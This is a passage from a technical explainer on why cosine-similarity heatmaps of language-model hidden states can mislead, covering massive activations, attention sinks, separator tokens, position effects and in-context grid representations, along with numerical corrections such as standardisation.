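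Training a model to follow instructions usually leaves the spikes where they were. Sun, Chen and colleagues found one exception in Mixtral, where newline tokens had spikes before this training but not after it. Results for a base model therefore don't always carry over to its chat version.

### How architecture changes the spikes

A language model can perform well without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a Llama-style model with seven billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. They measured the largest activation and the share of attention heads with a sink, defined as a position in the first half of the text that receives more than 30% of the attention on average. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

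| Design | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalisation after each block, but before it only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function, DynamicTanh, in place of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Attention with a gate for each channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
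| Attention with a gate for each head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |

Normalising a block's output limits how much it can add to the residual stream, so the spike cannot grow as large. The sinks remain, so bright columns on an attention map do not imply bright dots on a similarity map. Gated attention removes most of the sinks as well. It multiplies the attention output by factors that depend on the current state, which lets a head reduce its contribution without directing attention to a sink.

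In a related earlier experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in small GPT-2 models an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. The massive activations disappeared, and the models predicted text equally well. Together, these experiments suggest that ordinary models use spike tokens as a substitute for a constant or a switch that the architecture lacks.

A smaller spike can still dominate the cosine. If two tokens share a spike of length 92 and the rest of each state has a length of 13, as in the LLaMA2-7B estimate, their cosine is 0.98. The experimental results include the largest activation but not the length of the rest of the state, so they don't establish that the dots disappear. Finding out would require drawing the heatmaps.

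Spikes appear and disappear across the layers of hybrid models, which replace many full attention layers with linear attention. A linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed the main sink token through five types of hybrid. With one full attention layer in every twelve, the token's largest activation peaked immediately before a full attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. In a model they examined in detail, one layer wrote the spike, and the next used the token as a sink and then largely cancelled the spike.

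When full attention layers are more frequent, the peaks merge into a plateau. In one type of hybrid model with 1.3 billion parameters, the activation between peaks averaged 18% of the weaker neighbouring peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% when one in six did, and 78% when one in three did. Su and colleagues found the same arrangement in 12 public models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. Adding gates to the full attention layers made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them.

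In a hybrid's heatmap, bright dots could therefore appear at the separators in one layer, disappear in the next and return several layers later. This timing depends on where the designers placed the full attention layers, though it could look as if the model were repeatedly checking the pattern. The dots may also change less than the activations do. If a spike of 2,968 fell to 18% of its length, two separators that shared it would still have a cosine similarity of 0.999, given a remainder of length 13 in each activation. Su and colleagues measured the size of the activations, not the cosines, so we don't yet know how strongly the dots would flicker.

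## Why other separators and frequent words look only faintly alike

A separator without massive activations starts with the same token embedding each time it occurs, but the layers add different information to each occurrence. Its copies therefore end up only slightly more alike than unrelated tokens and form a faint grid on the heatmap. Spike tokens, by contrast, have nearly identical states whatever the context.

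Suppose the embedding alone would give two copies of a token a cosine of 0.1. In a layer where unrelated tokens score 0.6, the copies would score about 0.64. That difference is easy to miss in one cell, but in a prompt with 25 groups the bars fill 600 cells at regular intervals, so the lattice may still be visible.

### Frequent words in different contexts

Ethayarajh measured how much a word's state depends on context by averaging the cosine similarity between its occurrences in different sentences. A word with the same state everywhere scores 1. Ethayarajh tested words that appeared in at least five different contexts and again subtracted each layer's background similarity.

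Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest similarity scores in every layer. In ELMo, "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to" had the lowest averages. These words have few distinct meanings, so Ethayarajh attributes the variation to the range of contexts they appear in. Scores also fell with depth in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo.

Cosine similarity also underestimates how similar frequent words are in meaning. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used 5,423 pairs of short texts that share a noun or verb, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. They averaged the word's states over BERT's last four layers in each text and compared the two averages.

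Each doubling of a word's frequency in BERT's training text was associated with a drop in cosine of 0.011 for pairs with the same meaning and 0.014 for pairs with different meanings. In a second dataset, the drop between occurrences of the same word was 0.020. At these rates, the cosine for a word 1,000 times as frequent as another would be 0.11 to 0.20 lower. The effect persisted after controlling for the number of meanings, but frequency alone explained only about 13% of the variation in cosine.

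They also classified pairs as having the same meaning if their cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples. Among the most frequent tenth of the pairs, this method labeled 25% as having the same meaning, while the experts had labeled 54% that way. In a larger sample of 39,621 words, the states of frequent words were also more spread out. The radius of the smallest ball containing the states of ten occurrences of a word correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

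We can't use these rates to predict the brightness of cells that compare one comma with another, because the first dataset contains only nouns and verbs. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) proposes a correction based on frequency but treats function words separately. It suggests that the vector length of function words is mostly independent of their frequency.

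### Punctuation in phrases with the same meaning

Two full stops usually follow sentences with different meanings, so their states could differ for that reason alone. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, reduced this problem by comparing phrases that mean nearly the same thing. They sampled 4,000 pairs from a paraphrase database that records which words in each pair correspond, ran each phrase through BERT separately, and compared matching tokens in the last layer.

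The cosines of matching punctuation marks varied more widely than those of other tokens. Commas and full stops had the widest spread.

| Matching mark | First phrase | Second phrase | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | it is important, however, | however, it should be | 0.08 |
| Comma | okay, i'm sorry | oh, i am so sorry | 0.84 |
| Full stop | well, it's true. | this is true. | 0.19 |
| Question mark | where have you come from? | where are you from? | 0.94 |

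Position may account for some of this variation. Among identical words that matched, cosines tended to be lower when the word's position differed more between the phrases, with a rank correlation of −0.29. Question marks varied less than commas, but all except one came at the end of the phrase, whereas a comma can occur almost anywhere.

An example from Halevi and colleagues also suggests that separators are only weakly similar in BERT's last layers. For one text, they list the most similar outputs of a head that mostly pairs repeated tokens. The list includes "airport" with "airport" and "in" with "in", but no pair of full stops or commas, although the text contains four of each. The example covers only this text and compares outputs using raw dot products.

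Separators within one prompt may be more alike than these studies suggest. Ethayarajh and Burdick et al. compared tokens from separate inputs, but the bars in one prompt share much of their context.

### Separators as summaries of the preceding text

A full stop is the first position where a causal model can combine information from the whole sentence. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hidden state there contains the sentence. They took the state from five layers in each of seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, and trained a small transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from that state alone.

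For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect in every layer tested, including the first. Counting only exact matches, accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for more complex sentences. The simple sentences used 80 nouns and 16 verbs, which allows up to 102,400 combinations, so the full stops' states must differ enough to distinguish them.

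Those differences can still look small on a similarity map. Before the reconstruction, McCoy and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to the same spread so that rogue dimensions would not dominate. Ordinary cosine similarity does not include this rescaling, so those dimensions can dominate it, and the cell comparing two full stops can be bright even though their states encode different sentences.

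In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on many kinds of token in OPT, Phi and Llama models. They combined a token's states from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst.

They also deleted all punctuation from the input of four models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which scatters relevant facts through a long text. Deleting punctuation also makes the text harder to interpret, so these drops don't establish that the models had stored context in the punctuation.

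In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) left the text intact but restricted which tokens Llama 3 8B Instruct could attend to. Every restricted version could use the first three tokens and a window of recent tokens. Some could also use older separators or tokens at fixed intervals. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The cache is the stored information from earlier tokens that attention can use.

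| Tokens available to attention | Share of the cache used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | 100% | 77.8% |
| First 3, latest 256 and all separators | 47% | 77.2% |
| First 3 and latest 256 | 26% | 69.7% |
| First 3 and latest 380 | 48% | 70.9% |
| First 3, latest 256 and every fourth token | 49% | 72.7% |
| First 3, latest 256 and every fifth token | 46% | 70.4% |

At about the same cache size, keeping separators helped more than keeping extra recent tokens or tokens at regular intervals. All the restricted versions kept the first tokens, so losing the main attention sink can't explain the difference. But separators also receive a lot of attention, and removing them may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to stored information.

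Chen and colleagues also hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. The version with separators usually succeeded, while the version without them failed. But the successful versions had full attention in some of their first and last layers, so they could have read the hidden sentence directly.

How much a model relies on punctuation also varies. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set either the punctuation states or all the other states in one layer to zero. Punctuation is necessary at that layer if accuracy falls without its states, and sufficient if accuracy stays high with only its states.

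Full stops and question marks together were necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in a Gemma model. In GPT-2's later layers, the result depended mainly on the question mark, which ends the prompt and so can draw on everything before it. Full stops alone were necessary but not sufficient in GPT-2's first five layers.

Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the state of the first full stop with the state of a full stop from another prompt, then asked about the sentence that came before that full stop in the other prompt. In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched that sentence about 60% of the time at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The swap had almost no effect in Gemma. A faint grid could therefore reflect stored summaries in one model but not in another.

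### The next token and the shared boundary

A separator's state also helps to predict the next token. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary transformer uses each state both for this prediction and to provide information to later positions. They built a version with separate states for the two tasks. At about 1.6 billion parameters, it needed 2.6 times less training text than a standard model to reach the same prediction loss. A version with the same extra computation but no separation improved less, which suggests that the two tasks compete within a single state.

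Storing summaries of different groups makes separators less alike on the heatmap, but predicting similar next tokens can make them more alike. The effect of prediction should be strongest near the end of the network, because the model calculates its next-token probabilities from the final state.

Different separators may also share a component that marks a boundary. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. A language model described one SmolLM2 feature as responding to full stops and ellipses, and another as responding to several kinds of sentence boundary. It based each description on only 16 examples, so the descriptions are only suggestive.

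Suppose a separator's state is the sum of its embedding (length 1), a boundary component (length 1), and a context component (length 3). If all these parts are orthogonal and the contexts are unrelated, two copies of the same separator have a cosine of 2/11, or 0.18. A comma and a line break share only the boundary component, so their cosine is 0.09. Unlike the same-token matrix, a real heatmap can have faint dots where different separators meet.

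### Three explanations for the bars

In "dog cat dog | red blue red | five nine five |", the bars at positions 4, 8 and 12 could look alike for several reasons:

- They are the same token.
- Each one closes a group of three words.
- Each one comes before a word that the prompt has not used yet.

If two states share a component half as long as the rest of each state, their cosine is 0.2 whichever of the three reasons produced it, so the heatmap has the same faint dots in each case. If all three reasons contribute independent components of that length, the cosine rises to 3/7, or about 0.43, but you still can't tell from that number how much each reason contributed.

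Even if the bars store summaries, their similarity need not reflect the rule A B A. McCoy and colleagues could approximate a full stop's state after a list by combining each word's vector with a vector for its position, then adding up the results. For "red blue red", the sum is

red ⊗ p₁ + blue ⊗ p₂ + red ⊗ p₃

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. The dot product of two such terms is the dot product of their word vectors multiplied by the dot product of their position vectors. If the words in different groups have orthogonal vectors, the summaries of "red blue red" and "five nine five" are also orthogonal, although both groups follow the same rule.

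If all the word vectors contain a common part m, the summaries share

m ⊗ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

This shared term is the same for A B A, A B B and three unrelated words, so it can indicate that a group has three words but not which rule they follow. The full approximation also applies a linear map and adds a constant vector. These can change the cosines, but the shared term still doesn't depend on the rule.

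The later bars may look more like each other than like the first one. Averaging alone can produce this pattern, so a brighter cell at (8, 12) does not by itself show that the model has learned that every group has three words. If each bar's activation is an average over all earlier tokens with orthogonal value vectors, the cosine is 0.82 for positions 8 and 12, 0.71 for positions 4 and 8, and 0.58 for positions 4 and 12. Learning the rule could also make the later bars more alike, because only one group has appeared by position 4, which gives less evidence for the rule.

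### How the similarity changes with depth

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) examined 100 paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models. In early layers, states that pointed in a similar direction to a function word's state tended to be shorter. The pattern faded in deeper layers. On a map of raw dot products, it would make a function word's closest matches look dimmer than on a cosine map.

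The effect of depth also depends on the type of model. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found that function words largely kept their first-layer neighbours in encoders such as ModernBERT, but that the pattern reversed in decoders, which read only earlier tokens. Keeping the same neighbours doesn't require high cosines, since other full stops can remain the closest matches to a full stop even as all their similarities to it fall.

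The table compares ordinary separators with spike tokens in a decoder with rotary encoding. The entries for ordinary separators are expectations based on the results above, because these studies did not measure a full similarity map at every layer.

| Kind of separator | Layers | Similarity to other separators | Similarity to words | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Embedding | 1 for the same token | Depends on the two embeddings | Identical embeddings |
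| Spike token, such as the first newline in LLaMA2-7B | 2 to 30 of 32 | Nearly 1 with other spike tokens, near 0 with ordinary separators | Near 0 | Shared massive activations |
| Ordinary | Early | High for the same token, then falling | Usually lower than between copies | Remaining embedding |
| Ordinary | Middle | Often slightly above the background | Near the background, sometimes higher within a segment | Different contexts with a weak shared component |
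| Ordinary | Last | Variable, higher if the likely next tokens are similar | Variable | Context and next-token prediction |

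## What has been concluded from such maps, and where the inference fails

Token identity, position, a shared offset and separators can each produce squares or lattices on the map of a model that has detected no rule. Readers nevertheless often infer from squares that the model has detected the pattern. They reason that if it had, tokens that belong together would have similar hidden states, and the map would contain squares.

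Logicians call this fallacy affirming the consequent. The squares may still be evidence, but their weight depends on how often they appear without recognition. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(squares | recognition) / P(squares | no recognition)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the model has recognised the pattern. If squares appear in 95% of maps when it has and 90% when it has not, seeing them raises that probability only to 51%. If they appear in 10% of maps when it has not, the probability rises to 90%. A band along the diagonal is closer to the first case, because Zuo and colleagues found one in untrained networks.

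A model may also recognize a pattern without squares appearing in the map. If the component that encodes a word's role is a fifth as long as the rest of the state, it contributes only about 0.04 to the cosine similarity between two words with the same role. A map without squares is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the pattern.

### Similar first words in the running example

If "red" and "five" have similar states in "dog cat dog | red blue red | five nine five |", the similarity could come from their shared role as the first item in A B A, or from the bar just before each of them. Many transformers have previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and add information about it to the current state. Such a head would add nearly the same vector at "red" and "five", making their states more alike. A head that attends two positions back would do the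 same for "blue" and "nine".

The first "dog" has no bar before it, so it would not share this component. "Red" would resemble "five", but neither would resemble "dog", which could be misread as the model needing one group to learn the rule. The same cells would also brighten in "dog cat sun | red blue hat | five nine cup |", where no word repeats. Even a real signal for "first item" would show only that the model tracks where groups begin, because A B B groups also have a first item.

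### Nested arithmetic in BERT

Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on ListOps, a set of nested problems with single digits, and used maps of the hidden states to judge which tokens mattered for the answer. One of their examples, rewritten in ordinary notation, is

MAX(3, MIN(0, 5, 3, 4, 5), MIN(1, 8, 6, 4, 5), 5, 9)

Solving the inner lists leaves MAX(3, 0, 1, 5, 9), so the answer is 9. On Ballout and colleagues' maps of layer 1, all the digits resembled one another, which the researchers attribute to BERT's original training. On the map of layer 12, the most similar tokens were those of the shortened problem and the inner operators. The researchers concluded that BERT solves the problem in stages, much as a person would.

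Token identity alone can't explain this result, because the digits 3 and 5 also occur inside the inner lists, where they aren't part of the shortened problem. But position could explain it. The 0 and the 1 are the smallest digits in their lists, but they are also the first digits after MIN. The other digits in the shortened problem, 3, 5 and 9, are all outside the inner lists. A model that marked only the first digit after each MIN and the digits outside the inner lists could therefore produce the same map without computing any minimum. Putting the smallest digit last in each inner list would help distinguish marking by position from computing the minimum.

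The published evidence is two maps of layer 12 and a remark that the pattern appears in many examples. Ballout and colleagues give no similarity values and no control, such as the same map from BERT before fine-tuning. Their maps also show raw dot products, so some cells may be bright because the hidden states have large norms.

The choice of layer is another difficulty. A standard BERT classifier uses only the final state of the marker at the start of the input. If Ballout and colleagues used this design, the digits' states after layer 12 could not affect the answer, and the similarity between those states could at most reflect computation in earlier layers.

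They did test the wider claim that BERT had learned a general method. On a simplified version of the task, a model trained on problems of 20 to 50 tokens scored 99.9% at that length and 52.5% on problems of 200 to 400 tokens, against a chance level of 10%. But a model can beat 10% by using shortcuts. For example, if the outer operator is MAX and its list contains ten random digits, guessing 9 is correct about 65% of the time.

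Similarity is a poor measure of how important a feature is to a network. *Representation Biases* (2026) describes a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one easy and one hard. Features with similar roles in such a network can account for very different shares of the variation in its hidden states. One feature can therefore dominate a similarity map even when the network relies just as much on another.

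### Unexplained blocks in position vectors

In *Learning the symmetric group*, Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025) trained transformers to predict the order of a row of items after a series of swaps. In one experiment, the model took 120 swaps of adjacent items as input and almost always predicted the final order of 16 items correctly, although the training examples came from a method that used rearrangements of at most ten items.

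The cosine map of this model's learned position vectors contained smaller blocks within the 120 input positions. A position vector is the same for every input, so these blocks can't show that the model recognised a pattern in a particular series of swaps. They could reflect something that all the training examples have in common, or an accident of training. Petschack and colleagues did not always find the blocks with other group sizes. They left open whether the blocks mean anything, which is reasonable because we can't infer from the model's high accuracy whether it depends on them.

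### The word grid in Llama

The best-tested inference of this kind comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid and generated a random walk that always moved to a neighbouring word. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the resulting list of words, averaged each word's recent states at layer 26, and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough context, the plot looked like the grid. This is a scatter plot, but a similarity map of the same averages would also show which words are neighbours.

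Park and colleagues interpreted this as the model reorganising the words' meanings to fit the context. To support the plot, they measured Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the states of neighbouring words. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. In a preliminary test, changing the states along the plotted directions also affected the predictions.

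They also considered whether the model was just repeating earlier pairs. For n words sampled at random, the probability that a given word has appeared in a context of length l is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

A model that recalled each word perfectly after one occurrence would follow this curve. With 25 words, it would reach 95% after 74 tokens. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, matching neither this curve nor the corresponding one for two occurrences. This rules out perfect recall after one or two occurrences, but not a copying mechanism that becomes more reliable with repetition.

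*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes such a mechanism. An induction circuit combines previous-token heads with induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. In a random walk on the grid, any word that followed "apple" earlier is a neighbour of "apple", so copying it gives a valid answer without any knowledge of the whole grid.

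The previous-token heads could also produce the geometry. They mix each word's state with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. To test whether this is enough, Arditi gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

A plot of the random vectors showed no structure, but after this single step it showed a clear grid. If two adjacent words have four neighbours each, each word's new vector contains the other's original vector at a quarter of its length. Their dot product is 1/4 + 1/4, their squared lengths are 1 + 1/4, and their cosine is 0.4. Diagonal neighbours in the middle of the grid share two adjacent words and have a cosine of 0.1, while words three or more steps apart have a cosine near 0. A similarity map would therefore reproduce the grid's connections without any inference of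 a grid.

Arditi also switched off heads in Llama:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy after a long context | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

The third row shows that the geometry is not enough for good predictions. The last row fits both explanations, because removing the previous-token heads damages the copying and the geometry together.

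Arditi acknowledges that simple mixing does not explain why the grid appears late, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible answer in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. For a simplified transformer in which the current word determines which other words receive attention, they proved that each word's states approach a fixed vector as the context grows. The error at position k is at most a constant divided by √k, so halving this bound takes four times as much context. Repeated averaging across layers then draws the vectors of neighbouring words together. The proof assumes the attention pattern rather than deriving it, but that pattern accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

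Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying can't be the whole explanation. They alternated stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, both shapes were visible in separate directions of the states, whereas the researchers would expect copying to produce a single blend. Their numerical measure, energy, gives less support than the plots. Lower energy means neighbours are closer, but the ring's energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew.

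They then took the final state from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt. In late layers, this made the model favour grid neighbours, even for pairs that the ring prompt had never shown. But the grid prompt could have shown those pairs, so an induction circuit could have put the answer into the state before the transfer. In a separate test, adding one general "grid minus ring" direction recovered 45% of the difference in preference, while random directions had almost no effect. This result is harder to explain as the transfer of a finished answer. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph operate in parallel.

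A model may also represent the geometry without being able to make much use of it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models continued a walk well when it was placed at the start of their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, although the geometry was about equally good in both cases. They also did poorly when they had to infer a rule such as "move two squares down" from examples. Some exceeded 75% on the smaller grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, compared with about 40% at best when they had to rely on the walk.

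Ransome (2026) cautions in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* that a two-dimensional plot may show only one of several copies of the geometry, so a model could still use the others after an experimenter removes the plotted directions. Together, the studies show that the grid in the states is real and that simple mixing can create it, but they don't settle how much the model uses it.

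### Parallels in image networks and brain scans

Researchers have met similar problems with other similarity maps, including those that compare the layers of a network. Each row and column of these maps is a layer, and each cell shows how far the same pairs of inputs are similar in both layers. Maps of large image classifiers often contain a big bright block, which suggests that many consecutive layers represent the images in the same way.

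In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the blocks to a small number of images with unusually long activation vectors. These images dominated the main direction of variation in every layer of the block. When one direction accounts for nearly all the variation in each of two layers, the similarity measure reduces to the squared cosine between the layers' main directions, so the other images hardly affect the result.

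The dominant images in one network had blue backgrounds, while those in an otherwise identical network with a different random initialization had white ones. Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the block in all three training runs examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. Spike tokens can dominate a map of raw dot products in the same way.

Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found false structure in maps of brain activity. Volunteers judged overlapping pictures of faces and houses under 16 conditions, which fell into three categories based on the order in which they could follow one another. A map of activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, seemed to group the conditions by category. When the researchers replaced the brain data with random noise and repeated the analysis, the new map looked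 nearly the same, and its off-diagonal cells explained 84% of the variance in those of the original map.

The structure came from the timing of the task. The scanner's signal peaks about six seconds after the brain activity, so the responses to successive conditions overlap and a regression has to separate them. If X describes the timing of the conditions, β the true responses and ε the noise, the estimate is

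β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

If the noise is independent over time with variance σ², the errors have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. This covariance depends on the timing and not on how the brain represents the conditions, so some conditions look alike even if β is zero. A later description of the software package *BrainIAK* also traces the problem to events close together in time.

Neighbouring tokens pose a similar problem because they share much of their input. Arditi's random vectors, like the random noise in the brain study, show how much structure appears when the data contain none of the representation being studied.

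### Colour, order and the choice of examples

Automatic colour scaling stretches the palette over the values on the map, so cosines that range only from 0.93 to 0.97 appear in full contrast. On a fixed scale from 0 to 1 with 256 colours, the same values would span only about ten neighbouring shades.

Stretching the colour scale is sometimes justified. Against a background of 0.93, a cell at 0.97 can correspond to a cosine of about 0.57 once the shared offset is removed, which may be an important difference. Readers can't tell from the colour alone whether they are seeing such a difference or a range that is all noise, so the figure needs a colour bar and the background value.

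A few cells can change the contrast in the rest of a heatmap. The diagonal is always 1, so including it leaves 57% of the colours for values from 0.93 to 0.97. Leaving it out, as Halevi and colleagues effectively did, can change the contrast. A start marker with massive activations has cosines near 0 with ordinary tokens, which lowers the bottom of the scale and leaves only about 4% of the colours for similarities between ordinary tokens. Cropping the marker's row and column could then make squares appear in a map that had looked uniform.

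Automatic scaling also makes maps of different layers hard to compare, since the same colour can mean 0.3 in one and 0.95 in another. *TextNCA* uses a fixed range from −0.5 to 1 in all seven of its maps, so the rise in background similarity remains visible.

The order of the rows and columns determines whether similar items form a square or scattered dots. In the running example, the bars form a lattice at positions 4, 8 and 12. If we sort the rows and columns by place within the group, the same cells form a solid square, although no similarity has changed. Sorting by similarity, as clustering programs do, tends to gather bright cells near the diagonal even when the similarities are random.

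Petschack and colleagues' map of token embeddings shows how much numbering matters. In the experiment with 25 items, each possible swap of items i and j had its own token, numbered

x = (i − 1) + 25(j − 1)

Tokens with the same j are neighbours in runs of 25, while tokens with the same i are 25 places apart. The map had a regular lattice because swaps that share an item have related embeddings. That relationship is real and would survive random numbering, but the lattice would scatter into specks and a reader might miss the relationship.

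Finally, the published map may be one of many. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so one prompt gives 144 maps of head outputs. If each map had an independent 1% chance of showing a convincing pattern by accident, the probability of finding at least one would be 76%. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so at the same rate we would expect about ten such maps. A striking example is much stronger evidence if the researchers chose the layer, head and prompt before looking at the maps.

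### What the maps are good for

Once the model has run, a similarity map takes little extra computation. For a 1,000-token prompt, an eight-billion-parameter model needs roughly eight trillion multiplications, while the map of one layer needs about four billion, or 0.05% as many. Researchers can also make the map without training anything or first deciding which property to look for, so they can use it to find hypotheses they would not have thought to test.

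Investigating a misleading pattern can lead to a real discovery. Nguyen and colleagues found the dominant images and their backgrounds by investigating the blocks in image networks. Varying the colours of the training images then reduced the blocks. The grid in Llama prompted the experiments on copying, although the grid's meaning remains disputed.

Maps can also reveal structure that is hard to see in the original states. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) joined exam material from four subjects into one text. In the model's activations, the mean similarity was 0.17 within a subject and 0.14 across subjects, a gap of 0.03. A sparse autoencoder with slowly changing features produced clear squares, with a gap of 0.57. Part of that gap comes from the design, since slowly changing features make nearby tokens similar whatever the text. The negative values across subjects could also come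 from subtracting the average, which would give every pair of segments a cosine of −1/3 if the four segments were equally long and had orthogonal states of equal norm.

Eliasof makes the most extensive case for such maps, using token covariance maps of multiple-choice prompts in 14 models. Eliasof calculated each map's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for its variation. The rank fell in the middle layers and rose again later. Eliasof interprets this as the model first compressing the prompt and then comparing the answers.

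Several controls support part of this interpretation. Blocks that matched the context and the answers stood out more than random blocks of the same shape, and the rank hardly varied with depth in an untrained model. Eliasof copied the states of a replacement answer into the original prompt at the compressed stage. The replacement became the model's top choice in about one case in ten, so later layers use those states.

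Other results weaken the idea that the late blocks show a comparison. The late blocks hardly changed when the prompt asked the model to inspect the answers instead of selecting one. Prompt length, the number and length of the answers, the lengths of the hidden states and similar factors together explained 62% of the variation in how much the rank rose.

Massive activations could also cause the fall and rise in effective rank. With the lengths estimated for LLaMA2-7B, a 100-token input might have one spike token of length 2,968 and 99 ordinary tokens of length 13. The spike would account for 99.8% of the variation, so the effective rank would be about 1.02 even if all the ordinary states were orthogonal. Once a late layer cancels the spike, the rank can rise to nearly 100 without any comparison of answers.

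Eliasof found that the rank in Qwen2.5 7B is lowest at about 11% of the model's depth, which corresponds to layer 4. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the spike in the same model appears in layers 4 and 5 and disappears in the last two, so the timing is consistent with the spike causing some of the compression. Dividing each centred state by its length would not fully remove the spike's effect, because the spike also shifts the average that the method subtracts from every token. Recalculating the rank without the spike tokens would show how much of the compression remains.

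## Corrections and controls that isolate pattern recognition

A similarity map can mislead because a few coordinates dominate every cosine, or because the prompt has a regular layout. Rescaling the hidden states helps with the first problem, while the second requires comparison with other prompts. Neither step shows whether the model uses the patterns on the map. To test that, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the predictions change.

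### Four numerical corrections

Let x be a hidden state, μ the average state over a large sample of text, and σ the standard deviation of each coordinate over the same sample. The principal components u₁, u₂, … are ordered by how much the states vary along them.

| Correction | What replaces x | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | x − μ | An offset that all states share |
| Standardisation | (x − μ) / σ in each coordinate | The offset and the extra weight of coordinates that vary a lot |
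| All-but-the-top | x − μ without its parts along u₁ to u_D | The offset and the D directions of greatest variation |
| Rank correlation | The rank of each coordinate within x | The size of extreme values |

Rank correlation limits the influence of a rogue dimension because the largest value gets the same rank whether it is 5 or 5,000. In d dimensions, a coordinate that ranks highest in both states adds about 3/d to their correlation, or 0.004 at d = 768. But an offset spread over many coordinates changes many ranks, so rank correlation does not remove it.

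Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's states over 200 to 500 sentences, compared the averages, and measured how well the results agreed with the ratings. Standardisation worked best, improving on plain cosine in every layer except BERT's early ones. Rank correlation helped in every layer of all four models, though often less than standardisation did.

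Mean subtraction failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The rogue dimensions there vary greatly between tokens, and subtracting a constant doesn't change that variation, so one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar. All-but-the-top, with seven directions removed, did poorly in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one direction worked better in RoBERTa, but in GPT-2 it didn't help much to remove any number of directions.

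After correction, the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle ones. An apparent loss of word meaning near the end of a network can therefore be an artifact of the similarity measure. The test is less informative about single positions in a prompt, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of the context.

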